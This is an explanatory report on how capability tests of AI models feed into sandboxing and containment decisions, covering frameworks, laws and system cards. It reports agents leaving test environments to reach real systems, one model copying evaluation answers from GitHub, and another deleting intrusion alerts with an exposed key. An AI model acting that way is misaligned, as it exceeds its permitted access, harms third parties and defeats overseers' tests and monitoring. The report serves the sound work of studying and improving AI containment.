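# How capability evaluations of AI models feed into containment and sandboxing decisions during testing

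## How dangerous-capability tests are run and contained

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an attacker make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and British and American government institutes run their own. Unlike a written biology exam, a hacking test requires giving the model computers to attack, and a capable model may then reach machines that the testers did not mean it to reach. Containment refers to the measures that limit what a model can reach or affect during testing.

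A test result bears on whether a model should be released to the public. Whether it also changes how tightly testers contain the model during the next test is a separate question. That question became pressing in July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

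### The tests and the testers

Testers borrowed the capture-the-flag task from the training of human security experts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a version in which testers invent a scenario and tell the model that another machine on the network holds a secret, known as the flag. The model must break in and retrieve the flag without being told how. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began in February 2025 with a set of 40 such tasks and has since added benchmarks that measure whether a model can find previously unknown vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also uses the format heavily. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the format suits many skills and levels of difficulty, and that a program can score it by checking whether the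 agent has the flag.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for attack exercises, usually with several machines to cross on the way to the goal. The goal may be a flag, so ranges overlap with capture-the-flag challenges. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model plays an employee of a made-up company and attacks that company's internal systems inside a private test environment. Designers make ranges realistic to learn what a model could do to a real network. Anthropic points out that, because simulated targets look real, a model that reaches a real system gets no clear sign that it has left the exercise.

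Both formats test an agent, a model connected to tools such as a command line. A separate program, the harness, gives the model its task. The model responds with a command, the harness runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent gets the flag or the budget runs out. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement for Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework, which runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The sandbox therefore contains the model's actions, but the model itself runs elsewhere.

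Developers test their own models and also hire contractors. Anthropic works with Irregular, which supplies test environments, and says that such partners provide an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. Government institutes are also free from commercial conflicts of interest and have some expertise in national security. The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has experience running secure tests on frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

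Hiring a contractor splits knowledge of a test between two organisations. They can agree in detail on the scope, meaning which systems the model may touch and which actions it may take. But *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, points out that such an agreement assumes the environment behaves the way both parties think it does.

### Why testers take the safeguards off

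Released models come with protections, including the cyber classifier, a filter outside the model that detects and blocks dangerous hacking activity. Testers switch this filter off because if the model failed a task with it on, the filter could be the reason. The test would then not show what someone could do with the model after stealing it or finding a way past the filter.

Testers remove safeguards to different degrees. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models had no classifiers and none of the usual monitoring for misuse, but they kept their safety training, which shapes how a model responds to harmful requests. Testers sometimes go further and use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training. AISI wants access to such a version, and it wants to be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks).

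A model can also fail a test because it lacks tools or time. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. They rework the prompts, let the model try a task repeatedly, and build software around it that gives it access to files or the internet. This can change a result dramatically. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type. When another team built better software around the same model, it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when given several. Testers who had based their security measures on the first result would have prepared for a much weaker model than the one they had.

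Measuring a model's dangerous capabilities well makes the test itself more dangerous. Evaluators give the agent more tools, attempts and computing budget, and they remove the product's protections, so containment becomes the main remaining safeguard for people outside the test. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

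### The parts of containment

Much of the official advice on containment is very recent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice for anyone running autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises. Three American agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluation on 16 October; National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them. The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. All three came after the July intrusion, so they show what authorities now want but are poor evidence of what testers did before. AISI's toolkit, from 2025, had already classified isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer,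 and which network traffic is allowed.

Every command an agent issues runs on a real computer, so the most basic barrier isolates the agent's code from that computer. A container is the lighter option and separates programs that share one operating system. A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own operating system, which is harder to break out of. AISI's toolkit supports both, and AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests. The barrier protects the testers' machines, other runs on those machines, and the test records. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly worried that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, although it was already running tests in which the agent's task was to escape a sandbox.

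Even when an agent is confined to its virtual machine, it can harm other systems if that machine has outbound network access, meaning it can send traffic to them. The strictest setting is an air gap, with no connection to the internet. Short of that, the NCSC recommends denying connections by default where possible and allowing listed exceptions, and the American agencies want the exceptions to pass through a monitored gateway. These limits protect outsiders from attacks by the agent. They also protect the test result, since an agent with an open connection can look up the answers. Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, got around the limits of its test environment and copied evaluation answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

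Most tests need shared services, which can weaken containment. A package mirror, for instance, keeps copies of public software so that an agent can install tools without internet access. The mirror takes requests from the sandbox and may have an outside connection that the sandbox lacks. A fault in such a service can undo the sandbox's network limits. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, another commentary, draws the boundary around every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. The NCSC recommends separating the agent's environment, the supporting services and the servers that run the model where possible. This guards against one weak service exposing everything else, and against agents in supposedly independent runs reaching each other through a shared system.

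What an agent can do on a system depends largely on its credentials. The NCSC counts access keys, permissions granted between services, and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the extent of the damage it could do. Testers can reduce that by giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and keys that expire quickly. The ability to revoke keys also matters. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can work through other tools and services.

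All of these barriers depend on correct setup, and live monitoring guards against mistakes in it. In July, Anthropic and Irregular found that their tests had internet access neither company had known about, in runs dating back to April 2026. Reviewing transcripts of past runs does catch such faults, but only after the harm has happened. The American agencies recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning and outputs, the harness, the host and the network during the run. They also suggest placing decoys outside the boundary to reveal an agent that has crossed it, and keeping the logs where the agent cannot alter them.

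Containment includes the authority to stop a run, so that someone who notices a problem can act without waiting hours for permission. The NCSC wants named people responsible for each agent's operation. The American agencies add automatic shutdown of affected runs and a policy for what happens when a monitor fails, and the Australian guidance includes rehearsing emergency shutdowns. Stopping a run has to include cutting the agent off from its tools. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop is worth little while the agent can still use them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the American agencies also want organisations to begin or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

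A prompt influences what a model tries to do but does not limit what it can do, so it is not a containment measure. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope, and that may well be right. But the Australian guidance warns against relying on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards alone.

### Where a result can go

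If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, that result can affect the model's release. Developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and tie stronger protections to them. A model that crosses a threshold may be released with stricter classifiers, to fewer customers, or later than planned. In its early text, AISI similarly described thresholds as capabilities that should trigger action to reduce risk, and evaluations as a way to help judge whether the protections are sufficient for a system and its deployment.

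An evaluation result can also change the test environment for the next run. Testers might replace containers with virtual machines, close the network or have someone monitor the run. AISI wrote in its toolkit that more capable models and higher-stakes tests need more secure sandboxes. OpenAI describes a similar rule in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company says it judges at each stage, including research, whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Using results this way has become more important because, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

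A finding can change how a model is tested without changing how it is contained. In AISI's early scheme, a worrying result from quick automated tests led to a week or two of manual elicitation, and a further surprise could lead to several weeks of work with expert attackers. AISI also promised security in proportion to a model's potential capabilities, but the measures it listed (code names for companies, need-to-know groups and tests of its own systems against intruders) were mainly for keeping secrets from people rather than containing the model.

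### The environment comes before the result

Using test results to choose the test environment is circular, because testers must choose the environment before they have the results that would show how strong it needs to be. AISI notes that it is hard to know in advance which tools the model will need, how proficient it will be, and whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. Testers therefore base their choice on a forecast from earlier models.

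Barnett and Thiergart's paper gives reasons to distrust such forecasts. Passing a test proves that a model has a capability, but the model may also have capabilities that testing failed to reveal, so the old model's score is only a lower bound. Forecasts also assume that a milder "precursor" ability will appear first and leave time to react. The two abilities may instead arrive together, or the interval between them may be shorter than the gap between tests. The paper is chiefly about whether a developer can show that a model is safe, but its argument also applies to sandboxes. Security measures have to guard against more than the capabilities models have already demonstrated, and nobody can say how much more.

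Suppose a developer tests model A on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and it solves four. The engineers run it in containers with a package mirror that can reach the internet and a mirror password that never expires, and someone reads the transcripts on Fridays. This is reasonable for model A, which could not exploit a fault in the mirror even if it found one. Eight months later, the team reuses the configuration for model B, partly because it works and partly because a different environment would spoil the comparison with A. By Monday evening, B has solved 31 tasks. In the next task, the target machine fails to start. Model A would have given up at this point, but B looks for another way to the flag, finds the fault in the mirror, and reaches the open internet by midnight. Meanwhile, the release committee has seen the score and ordered strong classifiers for the product. The engineers also saw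 the score on Monday evening, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the configuration was still suitable for a model this capable.

Testers must choose containment before they know what a model can do, but early results can guide later runs of the same model. They can therefore begin with the tightest environment and the least dangerous tests, then loosen the limits as they learn. However, AISI says quick automated tests give low confidence about the most a model can do. Testers can also plan for the worst instead of forecasting capabilities. The American agencies advise them to design controls in the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The agencies' practices also let one risk assessment cover several runs, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one model but risky if the assessment is reused for a different model. OpenAI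 now sets teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its research systems. This lets it measure their ability to escape instead of guessing, though only for models it already has.

### Realism against isolation

Cutting every test off from the internet would remove much of the danger, but AISI gave its agents access to mirror the tools real attackers have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents used that access to act against real systems. A test without internet access may understate what a model can do, and the low score then encourages weak protections on the product and a weak sandbox for its successor. A test with access may measure capabilities better, but it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. In October 2026, 499 signatories of an open letter, including the AI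 researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for disconnection as the initial default for models that can find and exploit software flaws. InfoCom reports that for models that stay connected, the signatories want permissions weighed against how poorly anyone can predict the models' behaviour. Security experts who spoke to Alspach in July also leaned towards disconnection, at least for the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic has left the question open and called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Experiments can measure how much accuracy a test loses without internet access, and the loss may differ between a forty-task benchmark and a range that imitates a whole company.

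## What safety frameworks and laws require once a capability threshold is reached

A safety framework could specify in advance how tightly testers must contain a model by tying network access or sandbox strength to earlier test results. OpenAI's framework comes closest, but only at the higher of its two capability levels. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their thresholds mainly to decide when models can be released and how to protect them from theft. California and the European Union also require developers to report serious incidents, but a test that damages an outsider's computers may not count as one.

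### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with no human involved, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

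A High result in cybersecurity triggers three requirements. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. It must apply a set of security controls, starting during development. Before "large-scale internal deployment", it must also have safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. A High result in biology or self-improvement does not trigger this third requirement.

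OpenAI's April 2025 framework treats cybersecurity differently because a High model that can also act alone for long periods might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", and OpenAI could then be unable to track any of the other risks. But the framework attaches the resulting safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, a term it does not define. An engineer who runs a few hundred hacking tasks overnight could reasonably conclude that this is an evaluation and that the clause does not apply.

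Most of the procedure in OpenAI's framework begins when a deployment is planned. Every model the framework covers goes through automated evaluations before deployment, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may act without the group. OpenAI wants these evaluations to draw out the model's full capabilities, using a version that almost never refuses, but the procedure does not require anyone to approve the environment in which that version runs. OpenAI can start earlier if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, by choosing a point during development at which the framework will apply.

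An appendix to OpenAI's framework describes arguments the company might use to show that a misaligned model cannot cause severe harm. One is that the model lacks the access it would need. Sandboxing measures would support this argument, including limits on internet access, credentials, files and the model's ability to keep information between sessions. OpenAI also suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past simpler, weaker copies of the real security controls. If it gets past them, engineers would have a reason to strengthen the real controls before the next run. However, OpenAI presents the appendix as illustrative, so it could instead meet the requirement by monitoring the model closely, without restricting network access.

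The security controls for High models are firmer, and OpenAI says it "will require" them. They include isolating workloads, dividing up networks, giving each user minimal access, and keeping staff on call around the clock. These measures would help contain a model under test, but OpenAI wrote them to protect its models and systems from adversaries outside and inside the company. A team could secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and still let a test machine send traffic to third parties.

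The Critical level, by contrast, applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach the level. Acting on a forecast partly addresses the problem that testers must choose an environment before they have the result. Testing is part of development, so the safeguards would presumably have to cover it. OpenAI left the details of the safeguards for later, writing in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

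On 7 August 2026, before it had revised its safety framework, OpenAI determined that its then-unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was still promising to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. By 1 September, when it published OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had formally placed the model at the Critical level.

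In the meantime, OpenAI had written containment rules outside the framework. The August post requires the strictest security for all work on Astra and all other cyber-related work. It also requires monitoring of every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) that gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these rules, a model's capability level helps determine how its tests are contained, which the 2025 framework had left open for High models.

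These rules may turn out to be as strong as a framework clause, but they are less secure because they appear in a blog post, which has no amendment procedure. Changes to the framework go through the Safety Advisory Group. In its November account, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review those determinations.

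OpenAI paused a significant share of its Astra work but let the part that met the new requirements continue. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. If the new requirements are the Critical standard that the framework had left unwritten, OpenAI did what it had promised, but if they are an interim measure, the clause called for a complete halt. The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

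### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers novel kinds. The third covers AI systems in high-stakes settings that could plausibly carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research. No threshold covers hacking, so a Claude model's ability to break into networks does not by itself trigger any requirements under the policy.

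For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its current protections, such as classifiers and access controls, to more uses of the model. The industry recommendation adds security against well-resourced thieves, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level on a scale from the American research organisation RAND. For possible sabotage by a misaligned model, Anthropic plans to describe the model's capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk in regular Risk Reports. The industry recommendation includes restricting or monitoring what models do inside the company, which is much closer to containment.

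Anthropic's commitment for the research threshold is broader. It plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, including by AI systems. These logs could show that a model has left its test environment. The policy does not specify whether a contractor's hacking test counts as critical development work, or how quickly anyone must act on what the logs contain.

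Anthropic's earlier commitments applied more clearly during development. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now commits to delay in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead and a model that can automate AI research. In April, Anthropic (2026) confirmed on the policy's web page that it remains free to pause in other situations.

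That page also preserves an October 2024 plan for safety testers. Anthropic recognised that testers might need a model with some safeguards removed, so it planned to vet them for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their work, which it called a "compensating control". Vetting is a sensible protection against people who want to misuse the model, but it does much less when an honest contractor's network has a connection that nobody knows about, which is the problem Anthropic and Irregular found in July 2026.

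Anthropic covers the containment of its own tests in a separate document, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report's analysis of misaligned models has a part on sandboxing in training and evaluations and another on monitoring them afterward. Under the policy, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with what a Risk Report describes or track and report noteworthy deviations. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Anthropic could therefore loosen a sandbox for one set of tests and disclose this in the next report, which is due three to six months after the last.

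According to Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards have had to follow a set of best practices since the end of August, with no internet access by default. Anthropic applies these rules because of the kind of test, whether or not a model has crossed any threshold in the policy.

### Four kinds of protection

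The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", one of which concerns cyberattacks. It pairs these levels mainly with security measures against the theft of model weights and deployment measures against misuse. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. For levels about automating AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. Neither kind of measure is aimed at the machines on which Google tests a model.

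The table groups the requirements by what they protect. Numbers and letters refer to sections of each developer's text, and the Google column gives the heading each measure falls under.

| Protection | OpenAI, High in cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on release | 2.2, C.1: safeguards against misuse before external deployment | 2.2: development halts until a Critical standard exists | 1: classifiers and access controls for chemical and biological risks; no cyber threshold | Deployment mitigations: safety case before general release |
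| Protection of weights against theft | 2.2, C.3: listed security controls, starting in development | 2.2: standard not yet specified | 1: current security controls or better; stronger ones as an industry recommendation | Security mitigations: recommended level for each capability |
| Limits on internal use | 2.2, C.2: safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | 4.4: extra safeguards whether or not a release is planned | 1, 3.1: monitoring and risk described in Risk Reports | Deployment mitigations: safety case for large-scale use at AI-research levels |
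| Containment during testing | C.2: sandboxing and limited internet access as examples only | 4.4: covered in principle as part of development; no measures named | 3.2: no set standard; practice must match the Risk Report, or Anthropic reports the deviation | Outside both main kinds of mitigation |

Every developer is weakest in the bottom row of the table and strongest in protecting model weights. The emphasis on theft is understandable, because a stolen model can do harm for years and its developer cannot recall it. But protecting the weights does little to contain the agent's commands, which may run on a contractor's machine with an open connection.

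The requirements also take effect at different times. OpenAI's High level requires security measures during development but doesn't require misuse safeguards until release. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, so the company may already be using the model before the analysis is published. Only OpenAI's Critical level calls for stopping development because of a model's hacking ability.

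### What the laws add

GovAI, a research institute, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. However, companies partly use separate documents for regulators. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also serves as the public summary that the code calls for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond current law, so a containment rule that appears only there may remain voluntary.

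California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The term covers death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

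Suppose an agent under test breaks into a small web-hosting company and copies its customer database. Nobody is hurt, the agent does not deceive its developer, and the hosting company spends $300,000 on repairs. This would probably not be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The hosting company could still sue, and laws on hacking and personal data would still matter, but those rules do not depend on the model's capability level.

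The same event is more likely to count as a serious incident in the EU. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. The code of practice commits its signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer could claim this exemption for a closed test of an unreleased model, but a regulator could answer that the test stopped being closed when the agent reached the hosting company. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on the market. The Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026, after the July intrusion.

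The EU code also covers outside evaluators, mainly by asking developers to give them enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The paper proposes three levels of access, the deepest of which lets evaluators inspect and retrain the model, and suggests that level for models whose capabilities have jumped. The security risks it discusses are leaks of company secrets and misuse of the model by evaluators, and its remedies include confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and minimal permissions. Because this scheme treats a striking capability result as a reason to give testers more access to the model, it would need an accompanying rule that sets what the model itself can access.

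New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it cannot apply to any test from 2026. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. All of these laws impose duties on companies that develop models, so a government institute that tests other people's models has to rely largely on its own rules.

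### The institute's guidelines

AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This makes sense because a single standard would either obstruct hacking tests or give written chemistry tests network access they don't need.

But fitting the sandbox to the evaluation can lead to the loosest controls where a model is most dangerous. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but it allowed open internet access as standard in its cyber ranges, partly so that agents could download tools. This gave the least restricted connection to the models best able to misuse it. AISI accepts that it had judged this risk tolerable with earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

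The design of a cyber range may stay the same for a year while the models tested in it improve a great deal, so testers who look only at the design have no reason to reconsider the sandbox. With a capability threshold, someone would have to approve the network settings again when, for example, a model first solves a certain kind of task. AISI chose a different remedy after finding in July that agents had acted against real people and organisations. Its staff must now justify internet access instead of receiving it by default. This is an improvement because access is considered before every evaluation, but whoever decides still needs to know how capable the model is.

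### Should a framework prescribe sandboxes at all?

Anthropic argues against writing detailed controls into a framework. It says fixed lists of controls for future capability levels proved "overly rigid", and it prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about the remaining risk. It had already loosened its requirements in 2024 so it could adapt them as its understanding improved. This general argument is strong when applied to test infrastructure. A clause written in 2025 that required a particular kind of sandbox might by now protect against the wrong attack, and a team could satisfy it without thinking about the network. Security engineers can also work from established standards, including several that OpenAI cites, such as ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue of security controls.

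AISI's experience gives this view some support. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI concluded that monitoring built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Ordinary security practice focuses mostly on keeping out intruders and preventing data leaks, and less on the possibility that an organisation's own test will attack someone else.

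The outcomes in the current frameworks do not fill this gap either. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk are threats to human existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An intrusion at one company is far less severe than any of these, so a developer can meet the outcomes in its framework even if its tests harm outsiders. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework is also a weak commitment because OpenAI generally does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

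A better outcome clause could answer both sides. A developer could promise that no model under test will reach a system whose owner has not agreed to take part, and let its engineers choose the sandbox. OpenAI's August rules already include a similar requirement. The company designed its network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service would not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet. Testers can check this by trying to break out, and the requirement will still make sense after the sandboxing software changes.

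Checking compliance matters because a published clause is evidence of a duty but only weak evidence of what engineers did. The absence of a clause is also weak evidence of practice, since Anthropic describes sandboxing in its Risk Report although its policy sets no standard for it. Precise duties make lapses visible. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed its most recent set three days late. No framework gives a comparable figure for containment, such as the longest time an agent may run without monitoring. Anthropic commits to an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure and leaves out "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report had described the sandbox without finding out whether the sandbox worked.

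## What system cards and government tests had reported before the incidents

By the time of the July 2026 intrusion, developers and government testers had published a good deal about what AI models could do to a computer network. They had published less about models going further than they were asked to, but what they had published already included clear warnings. Most of this evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model on its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Developers used the results mainly to decide who could have access to a model and which filters to apply to it.

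### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

In November 2025, OpenAI rated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold in cybersecurity but expected models to reach that threshold "in the near future". It also rated the next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases the rating on three tests. On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, the model did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, it scored 90 per cent, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The large gain was on OpenAI's cyber range, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and counted it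 as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule suits a test of danger because even one escape in 16 runs is a containment failure.

OpenAI rated the model High because it "cannot rule out" the capability. It did not claim to have proved that the model was High, and it considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded and called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). Irregular, which also works for Anthropic, was more doubtful. Its *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" and notes that the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. A reader in February could fairly have concluded that the model was good at individual steps of an attack but struggled to complete a whole campaign.

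Two of the range results bear on containment. In one scenario, the model had to get past a network's intrusion alarms, but it set off too many and was locked out. It then found a key that a logging service had exposed, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and collected the flag. In another scenario, it took a password from logging traffic instead of finding the encryption flaw that the designers had planned. OpenAI fixed both faults. After the fix in the alarm scenario, the model kept trying similar things, without success.

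OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and counted it as evidence of skill. It also revealed a weakness in the test environment, because the agent had found secrets that engineers left in a supporting service it could reach. OpenAI does not report that the model got outside the exercise, but from February onwards the company had a published example of its model exploiting this kind of weakness.

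Some testers ran agents with fewer restrictions than customers got by default. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the agent runs in an isolated container with no network access unless the user allows it. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it enabled web search and disabled the product's sandbox and approval prompts so that the agent could run unattended. This is a reasonable way to measure full capability if a second sandbox surrounds the whole machine, but that outer sandbox then has to provide all the isolation.

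The safeguards that came with the High rating were also for customers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, lists training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and classifiers that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. OpenAI monitored internal Codex use after the fact and acknowledged that this could not prevent harm. It also narrowed its framework, explaining that it had meant the clause on safeguards for internal deployment to apply only when High cyber capability comes together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. In the same card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so one of the few rules that tied conditions inside the company to a capability result now depended on a result it could not reliably obtain.

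### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

In April 2026, AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out an entire attack on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

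Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI did not treat the failure as proof that the model is weak in industrial settings.

AISI then received a checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The gain over the earlier version could easily be chance, since each had only ten attempts. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement. A team that reviews its sandbox only when a model with a new name arrives would miss a change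 like this.

Anthropic had its own evidence earlier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that early signs during training pointed to a very capable model. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Staff began using the model on 24 February. In testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the card's cyber chapter, it also solved every task Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges.

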